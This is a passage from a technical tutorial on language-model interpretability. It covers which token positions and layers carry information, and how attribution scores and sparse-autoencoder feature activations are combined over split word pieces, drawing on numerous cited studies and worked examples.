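A column can't depend on later tokens, so the first one that can represent a whole word is the one under the word's last piece. The classifier from Kaplan and colleagues told words from nonsense far better at the last piece than one piece earlier. However, token erasure makes the individual pieces harder to recover there.

The same reasoning applies to longer stretches of text. A clause is complete only at its end, where there is often a comma or full stop.

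### Commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied how models track whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about how two people feel about parties. Both people are then invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous".

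They then replaced the values that the attention heads read from certain positions with values from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They also froze the attention weights so that attention could not shift away from the altered positions.

| Positions replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Preference phrases with their commas | −75% |
| Preference phrases without the commas | −38% |
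| Commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words that state the preference. In another version, each preference ended in a full stop, and varying amounts of irrelevant text followed it. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases with no added text, 0.63 times with 10 added tokens, 0.92 times with 18 and 1.15 times with 22. The model seems to rely more on the punctuation when the original words are further away.

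Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Sentiment corresponds roughly to a single direction in the residual stream. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed this direction at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The researchers conclude that nearly half of the effect passes through the commas. The logit difference fell by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, which suggests a smaller share, about a quarter. On either measure, reading only at words like "terrible" misses part of the sentiment information the model uses.

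Ordinary nouns can have the same role. In a template ending in "This movie is", GPT-2 collected information about sentiment at the word "movie" before predicting the next word.

### Line breaks

A line break can hold information about text that the model has not written yet. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the researchers found components that represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit". When they suppressed these components, the model more often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the words leading up to it.

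*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. The researchers tested 23 open models with a simpler method. For each of two rhyme groups, they averaged the activations at one position over many first lines, then added the difference between the two averages at that position in a new prompt. Adding it at the last word of the first line could steer every model to a new rhyme. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

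The line break often contains the information even when the model doesn't use it, so the two positions are easy to confuse. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the second rhyme word, which came about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

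| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break, though a probe would have suggested that all the large models plan there. In that model, patching the last word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the line break began to work. Patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

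The observer also needs the token IDs to find the right column. Qwen3 and Llama 3 encode a comma and the following line break as one token, while Gemma 3 uses two. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the separate comma had almost no effect. The extra token doesn't explain why this model uses the line break, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also encode the comma separately.

### A running count of characters

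Some information in a column doesn't appear in any token's text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42, adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model should therefore start a new line, but it has to work this out from token IDs alone.

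The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width. After layer 1, a linear probe estimated the number of characters since the last line break almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.985). But the count isn't exact, and a second set of probes, trained to pick the right number from 1 to 150, was typically off by about five.

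The model represents the character count across several directions instead of along one. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. When they averaged the activations for each count, the averages formed a curve with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The model compares the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, then compares that space with the length of the word it predicts next.

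Two interventions showed that the model uses the count. Removing the six-dimensional part from an early layer greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a second experiment, the researchers took a line of 42 characters and exchanged the average activation for its count, $\mu_{42}$, for that of another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

This changed whether the model broke the line, even though the text stayed the same. A column headed "called" can therefore encode the line's length, and a feature that responds there may be unrelated to the meaning of "called".

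### The first token

In many transformers, the first position has very large activations and receives much of the attention from later positions, almost regardless of which token is there. Researchers call this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position has useful information for that head. The first position can take this excess weight because every later token can attend to it.

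The first position can't contain information about the rest of the prompt, because nothing comes before it. Strong attention to it is therefore poor evidence that its word matters. The first position can also distort averages over a text. If nine vectors have a length of 10 and the first has a length of 1,000, the first makes up more than nine tenths of the total length. Observers should normally leave this position out of averages and colour scales. If the tokenizer adds a start-of-text token, that token takes the first position. Otherwise the first word of the text does, and its values need the same caution.

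### The logit lens and its blind spot

With $h$ for an intermediate vector and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the logit lens computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

and lists the tokens with the highest probabilities. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model but less so in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens replaces $h$ with $J_\ell h$, where the matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts.

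In Anthropic's comparison, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens was easier to read in earlier layers, but its output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it tended to skip intermediate steps and show the answer too early.

These lenses return only single vocabulary entries. A word split into several tokens has no entry of its own, so the lens can at best show a piece of it, such as "Tang" for "Tangier", and other words may share that piece. The problem is worse in languages with many tokens per word, such as Telugu, where the first piece may be just one letter.

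When the model has just read a split word, even the word's first piece may not appear in the Jacobian lens's output, since the lens is designed to show what the model might write next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the standard form of the lens covers only single-token concepts, and points to extensions for words and phrases of several tokens.

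A concept can be missing from the lens even if it has its own token. In one experiment, Claude read the same passage about past events under two instructions. When asked for the next word, it chose one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place. The model must have represented the tense in both cases, so a concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

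What the lens does show can still be important. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then had the model think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to change which item it named. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

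### Reading several tokens or free text

Patchscopes avoids the single-token limit because the model writes its answer in as many tokens as it needs. The observer can also prompt for a free-text description, which is useful when they don't know what to look for. But the answer then depends on the wording of the prompt, and the model may add plausible details that weren't in the vector.

A trained probe doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so it can predict a rhyme, a character count or a whole phrase if the observer has labelled examples. However, it can detect only what it was trained to detect.

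### A working rule

The best layer varies with the information and the method. The character count was readable after layer 1 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama 2, Patchscopes recovered split words at much earlier layers than the search for the closest embedding did. An observer who starts with a fixed layer may therefore miss the information entirely. The following order is a reasonable default:

1. Find the token that completes the relevant text. For a word this is its last piece, for a clause the punctuation after it, and for a line the line break. Nothing earlier can depend on the complete text.
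2. Also read the last word before the punctuation or line break, because many models continue to use that position directly.
3. Read the last position of the prompt, where the model has to gather whatever it needs for its next token.
4. Leave out the first position unless it is the subject of the inspection.
5. Compare all layers. With a lens, give little weight to the first third, and expect the last few layers to show the next token.
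6. Choose the position and layer on one set of prompts and test them on another. With dozens of layers and several positions, some combination will look meaningful by chance.

### Testing the choice

Patching is the most direct test. The observer needs a second prompt that differs in one relevant respect, such as the rhyme word, and leads to a different answer. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions match, which is why Tigges and colleagues paired phrases of equal token length. When the lengths can't match, the observer can count positions from a shared landmark, as Ma and Rui did with the line break. If patching in the vector from the second prompt shifts the output towards that prompt's answer, the vector contains information that can affect the output.

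Any large change to a vector can disturb a model, so the test needs a control. Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the last word with zeros, and separately with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both replacements rarely, if ever, produced the new rhyme, whatever the layer. The vector from the matching prompt produced it at a peak rate of 90% in Qwen3-32B and 96% in Gemma-3-27B.

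Patching can also overstate a position's importance, because inserted information may change the model's output even if the model would not normally use it. Ma and Rui do not rule this out for their own result. Ablation helps because it removes information instead of adding it. If removing the relevant direction makes the answer worse and removing a random direction has little effect, the model was probably using the relevant direction.

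When neither test changes the output, the information may still be there, because the model can also get it another way. In the party stories, the phrases and the commas each accounted for about half of the effect. Maar and colleagues suspect something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where steering at the line break was somewhat weaker than at the last word. They found two attention heads that read from both positions while the model writes the second line. In four examples, setting these heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next token. Before ruling out a position, an observer should patch it together with the other likely positions and check whether the combined effect is larger than that of the others alone.

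## Combining attribution scores over word pieces

Attribution methods score tokens, so an observer has to combine the scores of a split word's pieces to measure how much the word contributed. There are several rules for doing this, and they can rank the same words differently. Two pieces of a word, like two positions in general, can also each look unimportant until an observer changes both at once.

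### How the main methods score tokens

Let $f(X)$ be the output to explain, such as the probability or logit of the next token, when the model receives the input $X$.

Deletion removes one token and measures how far the output falls, $f(X) - f(X_{\neg i})$. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding. The gradient $g_i$ has one number per embedding dimension, so the method must reduce it to a single score. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of these numbers, so it is never negative. Input×gradient takes the dot product of $g_i$ with the embedding $x_i$, which can have either sign.

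A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline $X'$, often all zeros, to the actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$S_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 g_i\big(X' + \alpha(X - X')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the tokens' contributions. The scores of all tokens therefore add up to $f(X) - f(X')$, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps.

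Shapley values, which come from game theory, have the same property. The method adds the tokens one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each token's changes over all possible orders. In any order, the changes add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the empty one, so the averages do too.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the vector at every position into one part per input token and carries the parts through the layers with the attention weights fixed. It divides each MLP neuron's output among the parts according to how well each part matches the neuron. At the end, the parts' contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, "capital" contributes 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48 to the logit of "Germany".

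### Four rules for the same scores

Suppose a model judges a film review that contains the words "harmless" and "fun", and the tokenizer splits the first into "harm" and "less". For the logit of "positive", an additive method gives "harm" −0.5, "less" +0.6 and "fun" +0.3. (The figures are invented.)

| Rule | "harmless" | "fun" | Word ranked first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.30 | fun | 0.40 |
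| Mean | 0.05 | 0.30 | fun | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.30 | harmless | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.55 | 0.30 | harmless | 0.85 |

The three tokens together account for 0.40 of the change in the logit, and only the sum preserves this total. The sum also shows that the two pieces of "harmless" nearly cancel. Taking the maximum leaves out "harm", and taking absolute values treats it as if it had the same effect as "less".

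The mean keeps the signs but depends on the number of pieces. A word whose three pieces score 0.9, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.3, the same as the single-token word "fun", although it contributed three times as much. The maximum has the opposite bias, because a word with more pieces has more chances of a high score. If scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, a single token would average 0.5 and the highest of three pieces would average 0.75.

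Absolute values can still help reveal when strong positive and negative scores cancel out. If the individual scores are large but their sum is close to zero, the observer should show the score for each piece as well as the total.

Whether it makes sense to sum scores over word pieces depends on the attribution method. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to predict from BERT's attention weights whether people would mark a token as important. The network outputs a probability, so adding the scores of two pieces with 0.6 each would give 1.2, which is not a valid probability. Mihaila instead uses the maximum over the pieces. This fits the training labels, which count every piece of a marked word as important.

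The same paper applies this rule to thirteen other methods for comparison, including integrated gradients and a Shapley method, and excludes their negative scores. Under these rules, "harmless" would rank above "fun". The new network agreed best with the human markings on all three datasets, but it is unclear how much of its lead over the additive methods depends on the rule. Agreement with these markings also doesn't show which words the model used.

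Taking a norm before summing has a similar drawback. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) uses attribution scores to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. For most of their methods, the researchers reduce each token's vector to its norm and then add up the norms within each word. Norms can't cancel, so extra pieces can only raise a word's score. The researchers found low scores for prepositions and a wide range for nouns and adjectives. Part of this difference could come from the tokenizer, because prepositions are usually single tokens and rarer nouns are often split.

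How each vector is reduced to one number can matter as much as how the pieces' scores are combined. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared scores for English sentences with scores for their translations. When several foreign words matched one English word, as "20 Uhr" matches "8pm", they added the foreign words' scores. With input×gradient, the rank correlation between the two languages' scores was 0.06 when they averaged over the embedding dimensions and 0.72 when they used the L2 norm, the length of the vector. With integrated gradients, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.61, respectively.

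Consistency across languages doesn't prove that a score explains the prediction, even though these figures seem to favour norms. A measure based only on the size of a layer's activations, which doesn't depend on the answer, reached 0.70. A norm may be consistent partly because it reflects general properties of a word, such as its frequency.

Averaging is common for units longer than words. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average the token scores for every pair of sentences, one in the earlier text and one in the output. This prevents a long sentence from scoring higher just because it has more tokens, but the mean measures how concentrated the influence is rather than its total. A sentence of 20 tokens scoring 0.05 each has a higher total (1.0) than a sentence of four tokens scoring 0.1 each (0.4), but a lower mean.

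They then set negative values to zero, because these made their later calculations unstable. The order of these steps matters. For "harmless", averaging first gives 0.05, while zeroing negative scores first gives 0.30.

### When the number of pieces changes the result

Even an exact sum can depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a model answers "Morocco" to a question only if it receives the tokens "Tang", "ier" and "country", and the other words don't matter. The output is 1 with all three tokens and 0 otherwise.

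A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the three tokens can be added. The output changes only when the last token is added, so that token gets the full credit. Each token is last in two of the six orders, so its value is 1/3. The pieces of "Tangier" therefore sum to 2/3, and "country" gets 1/3.

If we treat "Tangier" as one unit from the start, there are only two units. Each comes last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. "Tangier" no longer scores higher than the other unit, even though the model and the text are the same.

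With $k$ pieces and one whole word, each token gets $1/(k+1)$, so the split word sums to

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

A word split into six pieces would get 6/7 of the total and a word kept whole would get 1/7, although the output needs both equally. This is a particular problem when comparing languages. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses nearly one token per character in Telugu. A Telugu word can therefore gain importance because it is split into more tokens, without any change in meaning.

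Other methods divide the same output differently:

| Method | Each token | "Tangier", pieces summed | "Tangier" as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Deletion | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For integrated gradients, the output is the product of three numbers that rise together from 0 to 1, so each token gets $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. Merging the word's two pieces doesn't reduce its total score of 2/3, because the pieces already rise together.

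If a name is split into two pieces and removing either one destroys the answer, summing their deletion scores counts the same loss twice. The sum can also be too low. If either piece is enough for the model to recognise the name, deleting one at a time changes nothing and the scores sum to zero, even though deleting the whole name could remove the answer.

DePass also depends on the choice of unit, even though its scores add up to the exact total. It divides a neuron's output among the parts with a softmax over their match scores. If three tokens all have a match score of 0, each receives a third of the output, so two pieces of the same word together receive two thirds. If those two pieces are merged at the start, their combined score is still 0, but the merged part receives only half.

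For questions about words, it makes sense to merge pieces into words before computing Shapley values or deletion scores. The results then don't depend on the tokenizer, as long as the model gives the same outputs however the words are split. Merging also reduces the computation needed for Shapley values, because ten words of two pieces each have 1,048,576 subsets of tokens but only 1,024 subsets of words.

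However, merging the scores hides differences between pieces. If the model processed "advance" and "d" as two words, as Llama 2 did in an earlier example, separate scores reflect that more closely than one score for "advanced".

### Experimental evidence on the choice

Ye and colleagues compared three ways to score a whole example in a prompt: summing its tokens' scores, taking the highest, and merging its tokens into one unit. In one of their tasks, the prompt shows "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", which fits both doubling the letters and adding two. Only one example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give this example a high score.

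They tested six models on five tasks of this kind and a simpler memory task. They normally scored each example by summing its token scores. Taking the maximum instead produced the same overall pattern. Averaging each example's token embeddings before computing the attribution also produced that pattern, except for input×gradient on a task about adjectives and capital letters.

The rule may still matter for words. The examples in each task follow one template and have similar lengths, so a rule that favours longer units could do little to change their order.

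The lengths differed much more in a test where Gemma-2-27B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table shows how much of the total attribution fell on that reasoning instead of the prompt.

| Method | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Input×gradient | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% |

With integrated gradients, summing the scores makes the reasoning look important, while taking the maximum makes it look nearly irrelevant. This is probably because many small scores add up over a long passage.

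An additive method isn't necessarily more accurate. In the main experiment, integrated gradients found the decisive example less often than the other two gradient methods, and the simple gradient norm usually did best of the three. Additivity makes a sum of scores interpretable, but it doesn't correct wrong scores.

A study of models that classify speech recordings supports merging first. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained the same model nine times with different random seeds and checked whether attribution methods highlighted the same parts of a recording each time. They measured the overlap between the top 20% of positions for each pair of models.

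Averaging fine-grained scores over each spoken word gave a typical overlap below 0.6 on tasks about the speaker's intention, such as identifying which action a command requests. Removing or altering whole words gave much higher agreement on these tasks, where particular words determine the answer. The improvement didn't extend reliably to identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender.

The finding supports whole-word tests only indirectly. A method can give consistent results across training runs and still be wrong, and slices of sound lasting hundredths of a second are much finer than word pieces.

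None of these experiments compares attributions for the same text under different splits, which would measure the tokenizer's effect directly. With an open model, an observer can take a word that has its own token, split it artificially and compute the word's score both ways. If the output stays nearly the same but the score changes, the attribution depends on the split. If the output changes too, the model may have processed the word differently, so a different score isn't necessarily an error.

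### Answers with several pieces

The word being explained can also be split into pieces. A common shortcut is to attribute only its first piece, as Rahimi and colleagues do for the next word in a story. In Llama 2 and Phi-2, the first piece sometimes decodes to an empty string because of the leading space. Rahimi and colleagues then use the second piece, to avoid explaining why the model predicted a space.

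First-piece attribution has the same weakness as first-piece probability, since an explanation of "Tang" applies to the Tang dynasty as well as Tangier. A contrastive explanation is meant to show why the model preferred one answer to another, and it subtracts the second answer's score from the first's. If both answers begin with the same piece, every input token gets a contrastive score of zero, so first-piece attribution can't explain the preference at all.

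The alternative is to explain the whole answer. Its log-probability is the sum of its pieces' log-probabilities, plus a term for the word's ending where that matters, so additive attribution scores for each piece can be summed too. But each piece also depends on the pieces before it. Once a model has written "Tang", its prediction of "ier" may depend mostly on "Tang" and very little on the question.

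Walker and Ewetz deal with this by passing influence back through the generated text. Suppose "Tang" receives 80% of its influence from "Morocco" in the prompt and 20% from "port", while "ier" receives 90% from "Tang" and 10% from "Morocco". The direct scores for "ier" assign only 10% to the prompt. Passing the 90% back through "Tang" gives

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

for "Morocco" and $0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.18$ for "port". In tests on whole sentences, this method predicted better than direct scores which prompt sentences would most reduce the output's probability when removed. It assumes that influence combines linearly and is never negative, so the percentages are a simplified account of what happens in the model.

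### Checking with whole-word deletion

Deleting a whole word and measuring the change in output is a check that doesn't depend on how the pieces' scores were combined. Deleting only one piece isn't a substitute, because the remaining pieces may spell another word. If a tokenizer split "slower" into s · low · er, for example, removing "s" would leave "lower", and the change in output would measure the difference between the two words rather than the importance of "slower".

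There are several ways to remove a word. Ye and colleagues block attention to the deleted tokens in every layer and keep the other tokens in their original positions. Blocking attention only in later layers would not be enough, because the last piece may already contain information from the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues instead build a new prompt from the remaining tokens, while Walker and Ewetz replace deleted sentences with end-of-text tokens.

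Zaman and Belinkov warn, as does Mihaila, that all of these can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the text is strange and not because the word mattered. Replacing the word with a plausible neutral one reduces this risk, but the replacement has its own meaning. Trying two methods helps, as does deleting several low-scoring words as a control.

The observer should keep the sign of the change. Hong and colleagues report its absolute size relative to the original probability, which doesn't distinguish a word that supported the answer from one that opposed it. In the film review, deleting "harmless" should lower the logit only slightly if the sum of 0.10 is a good guide, but substantially if the maximum of 0.60 is. When words interact, the change from deleting a word may not exactly match its attribution score. In the Morocco example, deleting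 "Tangier" lowers the output by 1, while its Shapley value is 1/2 or 2/3.

Deleting a word can have little effect even when the word carries information. In one of the tasks by Ye and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B had to choose between two rules. Without the decisive example, it got 98% of the answers right when the first rule was correct, but only 0.5% when the second was. The model used the first rule by default, so deletion could reveal the example's importance only when the second rule applied. Deletion can also have little effect when the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt.

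A reported word score should therefore come with three things:

1. **The unit.** State whether the method scored tokens or whole words, and whether the output was a first piece or a complete answer.
2. **The aggregation.** Give the rule for combining pieces and say whether any norm, absolute value or removal of negative scores came before it. For integrated gradients, name the baseline too.
3. **The deletion check.** Give the change in output after deleting the whole word, the method of deletion and the result for control words.

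A write-up of word scores could read, "We summed integrated gradients over all the pieces of each word, using a zero baseline and the log-probability of the complete answer as the target. Replacing the highest-scoring word with a neutral one lowered that log-probability by 2.1, compared with a median of 0.3 when we replaced each of ten control words."

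## Combining feature activations over word pieces

Additive attribution scores divide a known total among the tokens, so it makes sense to sum the scores for a word's pieces. A feature activation isn't a share of any total, and its value at the last piece of a split word may already reflect the earlier pieces. How to combine the activations therefore depends on what the feature detects, and the observer often has to infer that from the same trace.

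### How a sparse autoencoder produces the values

A sparse autoencoder takes the model's vector $x$ at one position and layer, turns it into a list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the vector matches one pattern, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. The constants $b$ are also learned. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few features active. The autoencoder in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 6,144 features and allows only 8 to be active for any token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues gave an early demonstration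 in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), extracting many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

The autoencoder processes each position separately and receives neither token IDs nor neighbouring vectors, so it can detect a split word only where the model has already combined the pieces, normally at the last piece.

### Why the highlighted token misleads

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts in which it is most active and highlighting the tokens with the highest values. Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose a feature that responds to places in Canada has activations of 0, 0 and 8 on these pieces. The display highlights "ary". If the other examples are split names too, a researcher sees a column of word endings and may conclude that the feature detects a suffix.

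The highlight shows where a feature is active, which can be a different place from the text that activated it. Hong and colleagues measure how much each input token contributed to a direction's value at one position, using the same decomposition as for logits. They tested this with a direction that a probe had learned for untruthful content. Llama 2 7B answered 10.2% of questions correctly when the prompt contained misinformation. Hiding the tokens whose own vectors looked untruthful raised this to 25.7%, while hiding the same number of tokens that contributed most to the untruthful direction raised it to 43.1%. However, the first method did better for two Qwen2 models on another dataset.

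Automatic labels can also be wrong about what a feature responds to. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that a language model had labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", but that identified examples about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. A label that fits a feature's strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature named for code errors also fires on many other things.

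### Features that identify a token

The opposite mistake is to interpret a token detector as a concept detector. A feature that fires whenever the current token is "bank" will have examples that make it look like a finance feature, even if it fires just as strongly on river banks.

Such features may be common. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used autoencoder for the smallest GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short token sequences occur over a million times more often than others. An autoencoder can reduce its average error most by reproducing those sequences accurately.

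In one test, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model every vocabulary entry by itself, after a start-of-text token, and recorded which features responded. In layer 8, 76% of features did. These aren't necessarily all token detectors, because a feature for Canada should also respond to "Canada" with no context. A minority of features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, which is stronger evidence of a different kind of feature. Dooms and Wilhelm found these more semantically interesting.

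Their remedy, the tokenized autoencoder, adds a lookup table $L$ with one learned vector for each vocabulary entry $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + L(t)$$

The table supplies the part of the vector that depends only on the current token, so the features no longer need to represent it. The new autoencoders compute feature activations exactly as before. They reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. In a blind rating of only 20 features, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one type of autoencoder. Dooms and Wilhelm call this result preliminary.

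For split words, the table removes some of the identity of "ary" but not that of the whole sequence "Cal", "g", "ary". This is probably an advantage, because when a common token sequence spells a word, a feature for that sequence is a feature for the word, even if it looks uninteresting in a list of statistics.

### Ways to get one value for a word

Suppose the Canadian feature also has an activation of 5 on "Canada", which is one token.

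| Rule | "Calgary" (0, 0, 8) | "Canada" (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Last piece | 8 | 5 |
| Maximum | 8 | 5 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 5 |
| Number of active positions | 1 | 1 |

The mean reverses the order because it counts the zeros at "Cal" and "g" as evidence against the feature, even though the model couldn't have recognised the city by then. As with attribution scores, the mean also depends on the number of pieces.

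Taking the last piece's activation and taking the maximum give different results when an early piece suggests another word. In "Tangier", a feature for Chinese history might have an activation of 6 at "Tang" and 0 at "ier". The maximum would wrongly connect the word with Chinese history, while the last piece would give 0. The sum grows with the number of pieces when a feature responds to every piece, as one for capital letters might. With an activation of 4 at each piece, a three-piece word would score 12 and a one-piece word only 4, so the mean is the better choice here.

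For features that represent whole words, the activation on the word's last piece is a sensible default, reported alongside the maximum across its pieces. If the two values differ, the observer should look at the activation on each piece before naming the feature. The number of active positions is not very informative for a single word, but over a passage it can distinguish a feature that fires once from one that stays active throughout.

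### Evidence from classifiers

Researchers have compared some of these rules by training classifiers on pooled features. They pooled over whole prompts, so their results are only indirect evidence about word pieces.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tried to detect harmful questions about biological weapons. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt worked better on synthetic prompts, while using only the last token worked better on prompts written by people. They don't know why, but suggest that taking the maximum may lead to overfitting, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They call both methods lossy and present the work as preliminary.

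Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on features with classifiers built directly on the model's vectors. The table shows how often the feature classifiers won on a random sample of their datasets.

| Feature classifier | Competing classifier on the raw vectors | Feature classifier won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

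"Learned weights" means the competing classifier learned how much weight to give each position. More than half of the features' apparent advantage disappeared once that classifier could also use the whole prompt, so much of the gain in the second row had come from using more tokens.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report more positive results in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They add up each feature's activations over the text and convert the sum to 1 if it exceeds 1, and to 0 otherwise. On toxic messages in several languages, this gave F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the model's raw vectors. But the raw-vector classifier received only the last token, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of reading the whole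 message.

The two teams also disagree about converting activations to 0 and 1. This helped Gallifant and colleagues when they summed all features, but Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they applied the same threshold to maximum values. With a sum, whether a feature passes the threshold depends partly on the number of tokens. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on each of four pieces passes, while one with 0.9 on a single token does not.

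Reading only the last token can also mislead. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Its label was about statistical and numerical data, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so the classifier was detecting which token came last.

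### Grouping features in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features at particular positions and layers influence each other and the output. Many such graphs use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the model's MLPs. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with over a thousand features, so researchers prune it and group features with similar roles into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours.

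According to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people base these groups mainly on a feature's strongest examples and the output tokens it directly promotes. This assumes that a feature's role is visible at the token where it fires. Arora and colleagues call this assumption "locality bias" and tested it on individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction.

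Grouping features across positions also assumes that features with similar examples have the same function wherever they occur. This assumption can fail for split words. An observer may wrongly leave the Canadian feature out of a "Canada" group because its examples highlight "ary", or wrongly merge a feature that identifies the piece "Cal" with one that represents California.

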